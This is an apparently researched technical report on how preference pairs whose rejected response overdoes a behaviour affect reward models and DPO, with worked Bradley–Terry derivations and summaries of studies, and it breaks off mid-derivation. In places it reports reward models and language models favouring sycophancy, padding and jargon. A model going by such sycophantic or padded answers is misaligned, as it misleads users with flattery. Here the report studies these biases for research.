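# Hard negatives in preference data and their effect on reward models and direct preference optimisation

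## Preference pairs, reward models, DPO and hard negatives

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

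The effect of training on a preference pair depends a good deal on the worse response. Often this response clearly lacks a quality the developers want. Sometimes it comes close to the better response, and researchers then call it a hard negative. Researchers have paid less attention to responses that have too much of the wanted quality, such as too many warnings, too much praise or a three-paragraph apology. Training against these responses might teach a model to moderate the quality or to drop it altogether, and few experiments have tested which.

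### How a preference pair comes about

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers sample two responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model and a human labeller picks one. The pick becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

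Labels often start out more detailed than a binary choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Even with the finer scale, developers reduce the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. Other datasets start with a separate rating for each response, and their builders pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

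Developers can also construct pairs. Lambert's example is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the constraint in its prompt and another without it, and the constrained poem becomes the chosen response. A developer could similarly make an overdone response by asking a model to exaggerate.

Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the rejected one, and that both may be wrong.

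A medical question will serve as the running example. Someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Three answers give the same dose and the same advice about rest, and they differ only in how much they caution the reader:

- Level 0 has no caution at all.
- Level 1 has one relevant caution: people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease should ask a doctor first.
- Level 2 has a caution in every sentence, including the sentence about resting the knee.

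Suppose responses are graded by how much of a wanted behaviour they show, and level 1 is the best answer. Pairing it with a rejected level 0 response gives an ordinary pair, because the rejected response lacks the behaviour. A rejected level 2 response shows too much of it. The literature has no settled name for such a response, so this report calls it an "excess negative".

### From pairs to scores

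To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives the form that the language-model literature uses:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

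Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response. At a margin of 1, the judge prefers the chosen response about 73% of the time, and at 3, about 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula by modelling a fallible judge who perceives each response's true score plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. Long before language models, researchers first used choice models of this family to study how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between means of urban transport.

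This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising this loss over the dataset:

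$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the level 1 answer 2 points above the level 0 answer, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the level 1 answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training would raise the level 1 score relative to the level 0 score. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

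In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. The objective has a brake built into it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

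Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The first reason is directly relevant to excess, because a reward model trained only on comparisons of level 0 with level 1 will still score a level 2 answer, and reinforcement learning will use that score.

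### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective. For any reward function, the language model that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises or lowers each one according to the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

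$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term cancels. Putting the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$ yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

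The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with an implicit score in place of the reward model's score. A response's implicit score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. Because this score comes from the language model's own probabilities, fitting them to the preference pairs fits a reward model and the language model that responds best under it at the same time. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

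*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO's loss still contains the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model. This constraint limits how far the model moves from the reference, and a larger $\beta$ lets the model satisfy a pair while staying closer to where it started. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a margin of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20, while with $\beta = 0.5$ a difference of 4 is enough. Small shifts in token probabilities can add up to a difference of 20 over a few hundred tokens, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words).

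The reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model that produced the pairs. When that model is unavailable because the pairs come from a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Every log-ratio and every margin is then 0, so every pair has the same loss of about 0.69, whether its rejected response is the careless level 0 answer or the overwrought level 2 one. The losses differ only once training has changed the model. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

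### Where the term "hard negative" comes from

The term is older than preference training. It belongs to metric learning, where a network learns to place similar things close together in a numerical space and different things far apart. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained such a network on photographs of faces, in groups of three. Each group had an anchor (a photograph of some person), a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of someone else). Training aimed to satisfy

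$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ maps a photograph to its position, and $\alpha$, which they set to 0.2, is a required safety gap. Most randomly chosen triplets already satisfy this condition, so they add nothing to the training and slow it down. The useful negatives are the strangers whom the network places too near the anchor, and the hardest is the nearest.

Searching a whole dataset for the hardest negatives would turn up mislabelled and badly photographed faces. Even within a small batch, always picking the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, mapping every face to the same point. Schroff and colleagues therefore preferred negatives they called semi-hard, which lie farther from the anchor than the positive does but still inside the safety gap.

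*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to contrastive learning without labels. It defines hard negatives as points that are difficult to distinguish from an anchor, and sets out two principles: a negative should belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful negatives are those that the network currently places near the anchor. These principles conflict when there are no labels. If the task is to tell tree species apart, the picture most similar to an oak is quite likely another oak, and pushing it away trains the network to separate two pictures of the same species. The method therefore has an adjustable hardness setting, which the user can lower when such false negatives do too much damage.

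*Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) dates the first use of contradictory sentences as hard negatives in language processing to 2021, in work on sentence embeddings. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended hard negatives to preference data in *HPS*, citing both the face-recognition and the contrastive work as precedents. They argue that good sentence embeddings are impractical to obtain while a model generates its responses token by token, so they instead call a rejected response hard when its reward score is close to that of the chosen one. The scores come from the dataset or from an existing reward model.

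Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, use the older measure of how close a negative is in meaning to the positive. They train language models to recommend books, music and games. They advise more cautious updates on these close negatives, because a reader might have liked a book they never opened.

Two answers can be close in meaning but deserve different scores. For example, two ibuprofen answers that differ in one digit of the dose are nearly identical as text, but one of them may be dangerous. Answers in entirely different words may also deserve the same score. The interpretation of a paper's finding that hard negatives help or hurt therefore depends on whether its selection method measured closeness in meaning or in score.

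### Near-misses and excess

None of this work concerns overdone responses. The face and image studies are parallels from another field, and Zou and colleagues had in mind rejected responses that contain some harmful content and still score well. Face recognition also has no counterpart to a hard negative with too much caution, politeness or detail, because a stranger's photograph can be very similar to the anchor but cannot show too much of the right person.

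So it helps to keep two properties apart. A near-miss negative resembles the chosen response in wording, meaning or score but contains a fault. An excess negative overdoes the wanted behaviour. A response can be either, both or neither, as the ibuprofen question shows when level 1 is the chosen answer:

| Rejected answer | Near-miss? | Excess? |
|---|---|---|
| No caution at all (level 0) | No | No |
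| One caution, but about the wrong illness | Yes | No |
| The right caution, plus one needless extra | Yes | Yes |
| A caution in every sentence (level 2) | No | Yes |

A reader would spot the level 2 answer in the bottom row at once, and so would a crude program that counts warnings. But it is hard for a model that has already learned from ordinary pairs that cautious answers beat careless ones, because such a model may well score level 2 as high as level 1, or higher. The difficulty depends far more on what the model has learned so far than on the text. Findings about near-misses should therefore be applied to gross exaggerations only with care, though they apply more safely to the mild excess in the third row.

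### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair records which of two responses is better, but not why, or how much of the behaviour would be right. If level 1 is preferred to level 0, the label fits both a scoring rule under which more caution is always better and one that peaks at one caution. These rules differ only in where they rank level 2, which is not in the pair. If level 1 is preferred to level 2, the label fits both the rule that peaks at one caution and a rule under which less caution is always better.

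Finer labels alone would not fix this. The eight-point scale records how strongly the labeller prefers one answer, but a strong preference for level 1 over level 2 is still compatible with a rule that scores level 0 highest. Using both kinds of pair rules out the two simple rules, at least for this prompt. But the right amount of caution depends on the question, and the model has to infer it from a list of preferred and rejected answers. Someone asking about ibuprofen for a knee may need one warning, someone asking about taking it with a blood thinner needs more, and someone asking how to spell "ibuprofen" needs none.

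## What a reward model learns when the rejected response overdoes the behaviour

To fit both ordinary and excess pairs, a reward model must score level 1 above levels 0 and 2. Whether it can do so depends on how its score varies with the amount of caution. The two kinds of pair don't conflict if the score can peak in the middle. If it can only rise or fall steadily as caution increases, they push it in opposite directions, and the more numerous kind determines which way it goes. The arithmetic below applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the ibuprofen example and is a derivation, not a published finding. Experiments on real reward models follow it.

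### When the reward is a straight line

Suppose the reward depends only on the level of caution $a$ and is proportional to it:

$$r = w\,a$$

Training can adjust only the weight $w$. With a positive $w$, more caution always scores higher, and with a negative $w$, less caution does. An ordinary pair (level 1 chosen over level 0) has margin $w - 0 = w$. An excess pair (level 1 chosen over level 2) has margin $w - 2w = -w$. If a fraction $h$ of the pairs are excess pairs, the average loss is

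$$L(w) = -(1-h)\log\sigma(w) - h\log\sigma(-w)$$

The slope of this loss is zero where $\sigma(w) = 1-h$, which gives

$$w = \ln\frac{1-h}{h}$$

| Hard-negative share $h$ | Best $w$ | Rewards at levels 0, 1 and 2 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0, 1.39, 2.77 | All ordinary pairs, no excess pairs |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | None (every pair is a tie) |
| 0.8 | −1.39 | 0, −1.39, −2.77 | All excess pairs, no ordinary pairs |

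At $h = 0.2$ the model gives its highest score to the answer with a caution in every sentence, even though it ranks 80% of its training pairs correctly. A developer might accept that accuracy because human labels are noisy. At $h = 0.8$ the answer with no caution scores highest, and no value of $h$ makes level 1 score highest.

How far the rejected response overshoots also matters. If the excess response is at level 3, the margin of an excess pair is $w - 3w = -2w$. Near $w = 0$, each excess pair pushes the weight down twice as hard as an ordinary pair pushes it up, so the sign flips where $2h = 1-h$, at $h = 1/3$. At $h = 0.2$ the best weight is still positive, but it drops from 1.39 to about 0.53. In general, a rejected response $k$ levels above the chosen one flips the sign at $h = 1/(1+k)$. So if a developer asks a model for wild exaggerations rather than mild excess, fewer of them are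 enough to push a straight-line reward into over-avoidance.

### When the reward can bend

Now add a squared term:

$$r = w\,a + v\,a^2$$

With $w = 4$ and $v = -2$, the rewards at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 0. Both kinds of pair have a margin of 2 and a loss of about 0.13, regardless of how many of each the data contains. The reward is equivalent to $r = 2 - 2(a-1)^2$, so it falls with the squared distance from an ideal level of 1.

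These coefficients are the exact best fit for any $h$ strictly between 0 and 1 if labellers prefer level 1 about 88% of the time in each kind of comparison, because $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. If the labellers never disagree, there is no best fit, because larger coefficients always give larger margins and a lower loss. Even then, the peak still lies between levels 0 and 2.

A model that can represent the peak may still not be trained long enough to learn it. Starting from $w = v = 0$, one small step of gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to $1-2h$ and $v$ in proportion to $1-4h$. At $h = 0.2$, both increase and level 2 scores highest. At $h = 0.5$, $w$ stays at 0 and $v$ decreases, so level 0 scores highest. The first step puts level 1 on top only for shares between 2/7 and 1/3. The width of that range depends on how the levels are numbered, and with longer training the model learns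 the peak at any share. But Lambert reports that developers usually go through preference data only once, and early in training even the flexible model can behave like the rigid one.

So the share decides the sign only when the model cannot represent "enough but not too much", or does not learn to during training. A real reward model is a large network and can represent this, but whether it learns to do so for a given behaviour is an empirical question.

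A parallel from text embeddings shows both the overshoot and the benefit of a curve. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tried to predict which statements a person would endorse from something that person wrote. Each training example pairs the person's text with a match, which takes the same stance in different words, and a distractor, which reverses the stance but keeps most of the words. The distractor is a near-miss negative that doesn't overdo anything. They prove that if similarity of wording favours the distractor on average, giving wording less weight lowers the Bradley–Terry loss.

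The proof also shows that the loss is still falling when the weight reaches zero. If training continued to convergence, the embedding would start to prefer statements because their wording differs. Blair and colleagues therefore stop earlier, and their selected recipe runs for only 46 gradient steps on 750 examples. It raised accuracy on such examples from 48.3% to 80.0%, and on people's actual votes from 65.2% to 68.6%. When they swapped the labels on half the examples, the gains almost disappeared, much as the straight-line weight is zero at $h = 0.5$.

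Another experiment kept the underlying embedding fixed and compared two ways of scoring a statement. One used an inner product, which grows steadily along any direction. The other used squared distance from the person's position, so the score peaks at that position. On people's votes the two were about equal, at 77.9% and 77.6%. On the hard examples, where wording and stance point in opposite directions, the distance score reached 81.1% and the inner product 73.3%.

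### The missing comparison

None of the pairs in the running example compares level 0 with level 2, and yet a reward model will rank them. Because it gives each answer a single score, the two margins it does learn fix the third:

$$r(2) - r(0) = \big[r(1) - r(0)\big] - \big[r(1) - r(2)\big]$$

Between levels 0 and 2, the answer that loses to level 1 by less ranks higher. Under the straight line with $h = 0.2$, the model predicts that a judge would prefer level 2 to level 0 about 94% of the time, although no labeller has compared the two.

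*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these implied preferences become unstable when the learned ones are close to certain. In its worked example, two models trained on the same data learn one preference at 98.01% and 99.99%, a gap that randomness in training could produce. Both models learn the same value for a second preference, but the third preference, which the first two imply, is about 50% in one model and above 95% in the other.

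Suppose a response can show no caution (level 0), the right amount (level 1) or too much (level 2), and two reward models both give level 1 a 98% chance of beating level 2. If the first model also gives level 1 a 98% chance of beating level 0, it scores levels 0 and 2 equally. If the second gives level 1 a 99.99% chance of beating level 0, it gives level 2 a 99.5% chance of beating level 0. Both models would do very well on the pairs they were trained on. The difference would matter in reinforcement learning whenever the language model rarely produces a level 1 answer, because the reward model would then mostly be comparing levels 0 and 2. A modest number of labelled comparisons between those two levels would determine their ranking directly.

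### Training against amplified responses

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closest to testing this on real reward models. They studied five features that language models tend to overdo:

- length
- structure, meaning lists where prose would do
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

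To measure a reward model's preference for a feature, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer with more of the feature, then to rewrite the result with the feature removed. They compared these two rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original would also have picked up changes caused by rewriting itself. They used 100 queries per feature, and three people judged each pair. For vagueness, where the queries needed expertise in language processing, the three judges had co-written the paper.

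Two measures come out of this. Write $y_i^{+}$ for the amplified answer to query $x_i$, $y_i$ for the plain one, and $H_i$ for the human majority, which is 1 if people preferred the amplified answer and 0 otherwise. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores $y_i^{+}$ above $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |M_i - H_i|$$

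Skew is how often the model prefers the amplified answer. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

The four reward models tested were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. On average, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The training pairs may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was in list form, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Small preferences like these can have large effects. A linear reward fitted to a 54.4% split would give jargon a weight of only 0.18, but the jargon-heavy answer would still win every comparison in which nothing else differed.

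Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds synthetic examples that change one feature. They took existing pairs in which neither response showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary conversations that contained the feature at its usual frequency.

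Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and the human rate, ignoring its direction, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly moved. The results by feature were uneven, though:

| Feature | New pairs | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
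|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, and preferred lists about as often as people did, so reducing either preference moved it away from the human rate.

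This explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The intervals for both rises and for the fall in length include zero. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues computed the intervals as if the scores before and after training came from separate samples, so a paired analysis might have been more sensitive.

They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Length was still well above the human rate of 33.7%, and jargon was close to its target of 20.9%.

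### Why the target is the human rate

A good reward model should sometimes prefer the amplified answer, because people do when a question deserves a longer or technical answer. A model with zero skew on length would disagree with the human majority in 33.7% of the comparisons, those where people preferred the longer version. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the rate at which people prefer the amplified answer as the target for skew.

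A reward model can be sycophantic at about the right rate but on the wrong occasions, an error that shows up in miscalibration but not in skew. In the sycophancy results, the models' overall rate was fairly close to the human one, yet they picked differently from people in four comparisons out of ten. If a model and a human majority each chose the flattering answer half the time, independently of each other, they would disagree in half the comparisons.

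The new pairs contain no information about the human rate, because the amplified response is rejected in every one. In the derivation's terms, the added pairs for length, vagueness and sycophancy have a hard-negative share of 1. Training on such pairs keeps lowering the model's preference for the feature for as long as it continues. Whether this helps depends on where the preference starts and when the developer stops training. The models improved, at least nominally, on the three features where they began above the human rate, and got worse on the two where they began at or below it. The derivation would predict this pattern.

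The new pairs also differ from the running example because, for every feature except length, the chosen responses do not show the feature at all. The rejected responses show it, but not always to excess, and GPT-4o was instructed not to make the sycophancy rewrites over the top. For the ibuprofen question, this would mean choosing an answer with no caution over an answer with some. A reward model could not learn from such pairs where a curved reward should peak, because no chosen response has that amount of the feature. The experiment is direct evidence about training against amplified responses, but weaker evidence about pairs whose chosen response has the right amount.

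### Which response to rewrite

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote the rejected response to add a feature such as jargon, but that response was already worse than the chosen one. A reward model can therefore rank the new pair correctly from the original fault alone, in which case it learns little about the feature from the pair. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient on the scores of a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 when the two answers are otherwise equal, but only 0.12 when the rejected answer is already 2 points behind for other reasons. When GPT-4o makes an answer vaguer, it also usually removes some facts, and the reward model may learn to penalise the missing facts instead of the vagueness.

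The alternative is to amplify the feature in the chosen response and pair the result with the original. The two then differ mainly in that feature, so the comparison isolates it. The label is less reliable, however, because adding length to a good answer sometimes improves it, while adding jargon to a bad answer is unlikely to make it better than a good one. If the 33.7% figure applied here, a developer who always marked the longer version as rejected would contradict human judges about a third of the time. It would be safer to have people check these pairs.

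*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind built on comparisons of this kind. The researchers first ask a language model which attributes, such as factual accuracy, really determine an answer's quality. A language model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of those attributes, changing as little else as possible, and the original and its rewrite become a training pair. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with the largest gain in the safety category.

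The same method adds pairs labelled as ties. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use, and trains the reward model to give each a 50% chance of winning. In the straight-line example, a tie between level 1 and level 2 has its lowest loss at $w = 0$, so it pulls the weight towards zero from either side, whereas an excess pair keeps pushing the weight down after it has become negative. Ties are therefore the better tool when the reward should not depend on a feature, but the reward should depend on the amount of caution. The method's rewrites only make an attribute better or worse, so they teach a reward that peaks at the right amount only if the attribute is something like "suitably cautious" and the rewriting model judges that well.

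### What trained reward models do with length and hedging

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases, using plainly overdone answers to test for length bias. For each grade-school maths problem, they collected a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. A sound model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

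An older model clearly rewarded padding. It scored padded correct answers above incorrect ones at a high rate, but did no better than chance when both had normal lengths. Several newer models penalised padding, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias against it. This resembles the change of sign in the straight-line model, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training pairs.

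For hedging, the right amount depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues set out the ranking a capable reward model should produce:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so a reward model cannot treat both correctly with a single fixed weight on hedging. All five models preferred the wrong answer without the hedge, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". One such phrase is not excessive, so these models were penalising an ordinary amount of hedging.

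Fein and colleagues then removed the linear part of this behaviour. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activations for hedged and unhedged answers to get a direction, then deleted that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, every model preferred direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it had ranked wrongly. The models apparently already had this context-dependent preference, but a blanket penalty on hedging had masked it. This is consistent with a reward model that can represent the right amount of a behaviour but whose training has not made its scores reflect it. The same treatment reduced length bias but did little for sycophancy, which seems to have no single direction to remove.

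None of this shows that reward rises to a peak and then falls as a behaviour increases. Testing for that would require scoring the same answer with several amounts of the behaviour. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers, but they used them to check whether confidence tracked correctness. These tests also leave out warmth.

Some developers put the bend in by hand. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a small network that learns to predict the reward from length alone, without assuming a straight line. The method then uses the fitted relation to correct the reward model, and the two train in turns. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that caption images, gives each caption a free quota of uncertain phrases, which grows with the caption's length. Beyond the quota, it multiplies the reward by

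$$\exp\!\big(-0.1 \times \text{excess hedges}\big)$$

so that one hedge too many leaves about 90% of the reward and five leave about 61%. This penalty is flat up to the quota and falls after it. It discourages excess without discouraging hedges altogether, though it does nothing to encourage the ones a caption needs. It also relies on somebody knowing the right quota, which is exactly the information that preference pairs leave out.

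### Why a fixed test set can miss overcorrection

Skew, miscalibration and RewardBench accuracy are all measured on answers that existed before the reward model was changed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such scores cannot show whether a correction has worked. They distinguish three outcomes of training a language model against the corrected reward. In a successful correction, the true quality of the language model's answers rises, and in an overcorrection it falls; no other unwanted feature changes in either case. In bias substitution, another unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve. The two studies above use "overcorrection" more broadly, to describe a reward model's preferences rather than the answers that result from them.

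Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Training moves the language model towards answers outside that set, and the corrected reward may behave differently on those answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success.

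One demonstration subtracted a plain length penalty from a reward model's score while training a small Llama model against it. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and did not change on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible. This is evidence about length penalties in general, since the demonstration did not test preference pairs in which the rejected response overdoes the behaviour.

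The argument nevertheless applies to Bharadwaj and colleagues' results, since they did not train a language model against their corrected reward models. A corrected reward model that matches human judgements about jargon on 100 test pairs might still favour answers with too little jargon, or too much of something else, once a language model is trained to maximise its scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend including this training in the evaluation, with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

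## How DPO responds to hard negatives

A reward model can lower its scores for both responses in a pair by the same amount without changing its loss on that pair, which depends only on the difference between the scores. In DPO, the scores come from a language model's probabilities, which must add up to 1 over all possible responses. Much of DPO's trouble with hard negatives arises because, when the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses become more probable, and the pair contains no information about which ones should.

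### The gradient

Two log-ratios describe how strongly a model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, for the model in training and for the reference model:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

The margin is then $m = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant, so the gradient is

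$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Training steps move against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up and the second pushes the rejected response's probability down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both terms. It is the probability that the rejected response is preferred, according to the model's implicit scores, and it approaches 1 when the margin is very negative and 0 when the margin is large and positive.

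Every margin is 0 at the first step, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however hard it is. At first, hardness affects training only through the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which depends on how much the responses have in common. It affects the weight later, once some margins have grown faster than others.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple picture of this early stage. It approximates each response by a fixed list of features, so each pair pushes the model in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and any features they share cancel out. Suppose a programming task asks for the largest number in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the choice between largest and smallest. A rejected program that returns the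 largest number but never anything below zero differs only in that limit, so the pair carries little information about choosing the largest number.

In the ibuprofen example, the chosen response contains the relevant caution and a level 0 negative does not, so the DPO update promotes that caution. A level 2 negative contains the same caution along with extra ones, which the update discourages.

### How the chosen response can lose probability

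Take two answers that share their opening:

- Chosen: "Ask a doctor first if you have a stomach ulcer."
- Rejected: "Ask a doctor first if you have any doubts at all."

Suppose the model gives the shared opening a probability of 0.5 and each ending a probability of 0.4 after that opening, so both answers have a probability of 0.2. After some training, the opening might have a probability of 0.1, the chosen ending 0.6 and the rejected ending 0.2. The loss has fallen because the chosen answer is now three times as probable as the rejected one, even though the chosen answer's probability has dropped from 0.2 to 0.06. The opening's probability cancels in $\Delta_\theta$ because both answers share it, so the loss does not penalise its drop. Answers that open differently now have a total probability of 0.9, and some of them contain no caution.

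This shows that likelihood displacement is possible, but not when it happens. A small step of ordinary gradient descent gives a condition. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $s$ be the learning rate multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The step moves the parameters by $s(g_c - g_r)$, and to a first approximation

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) = s\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big)$$

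$$\text{change in } \Delta_\theta = s\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$$

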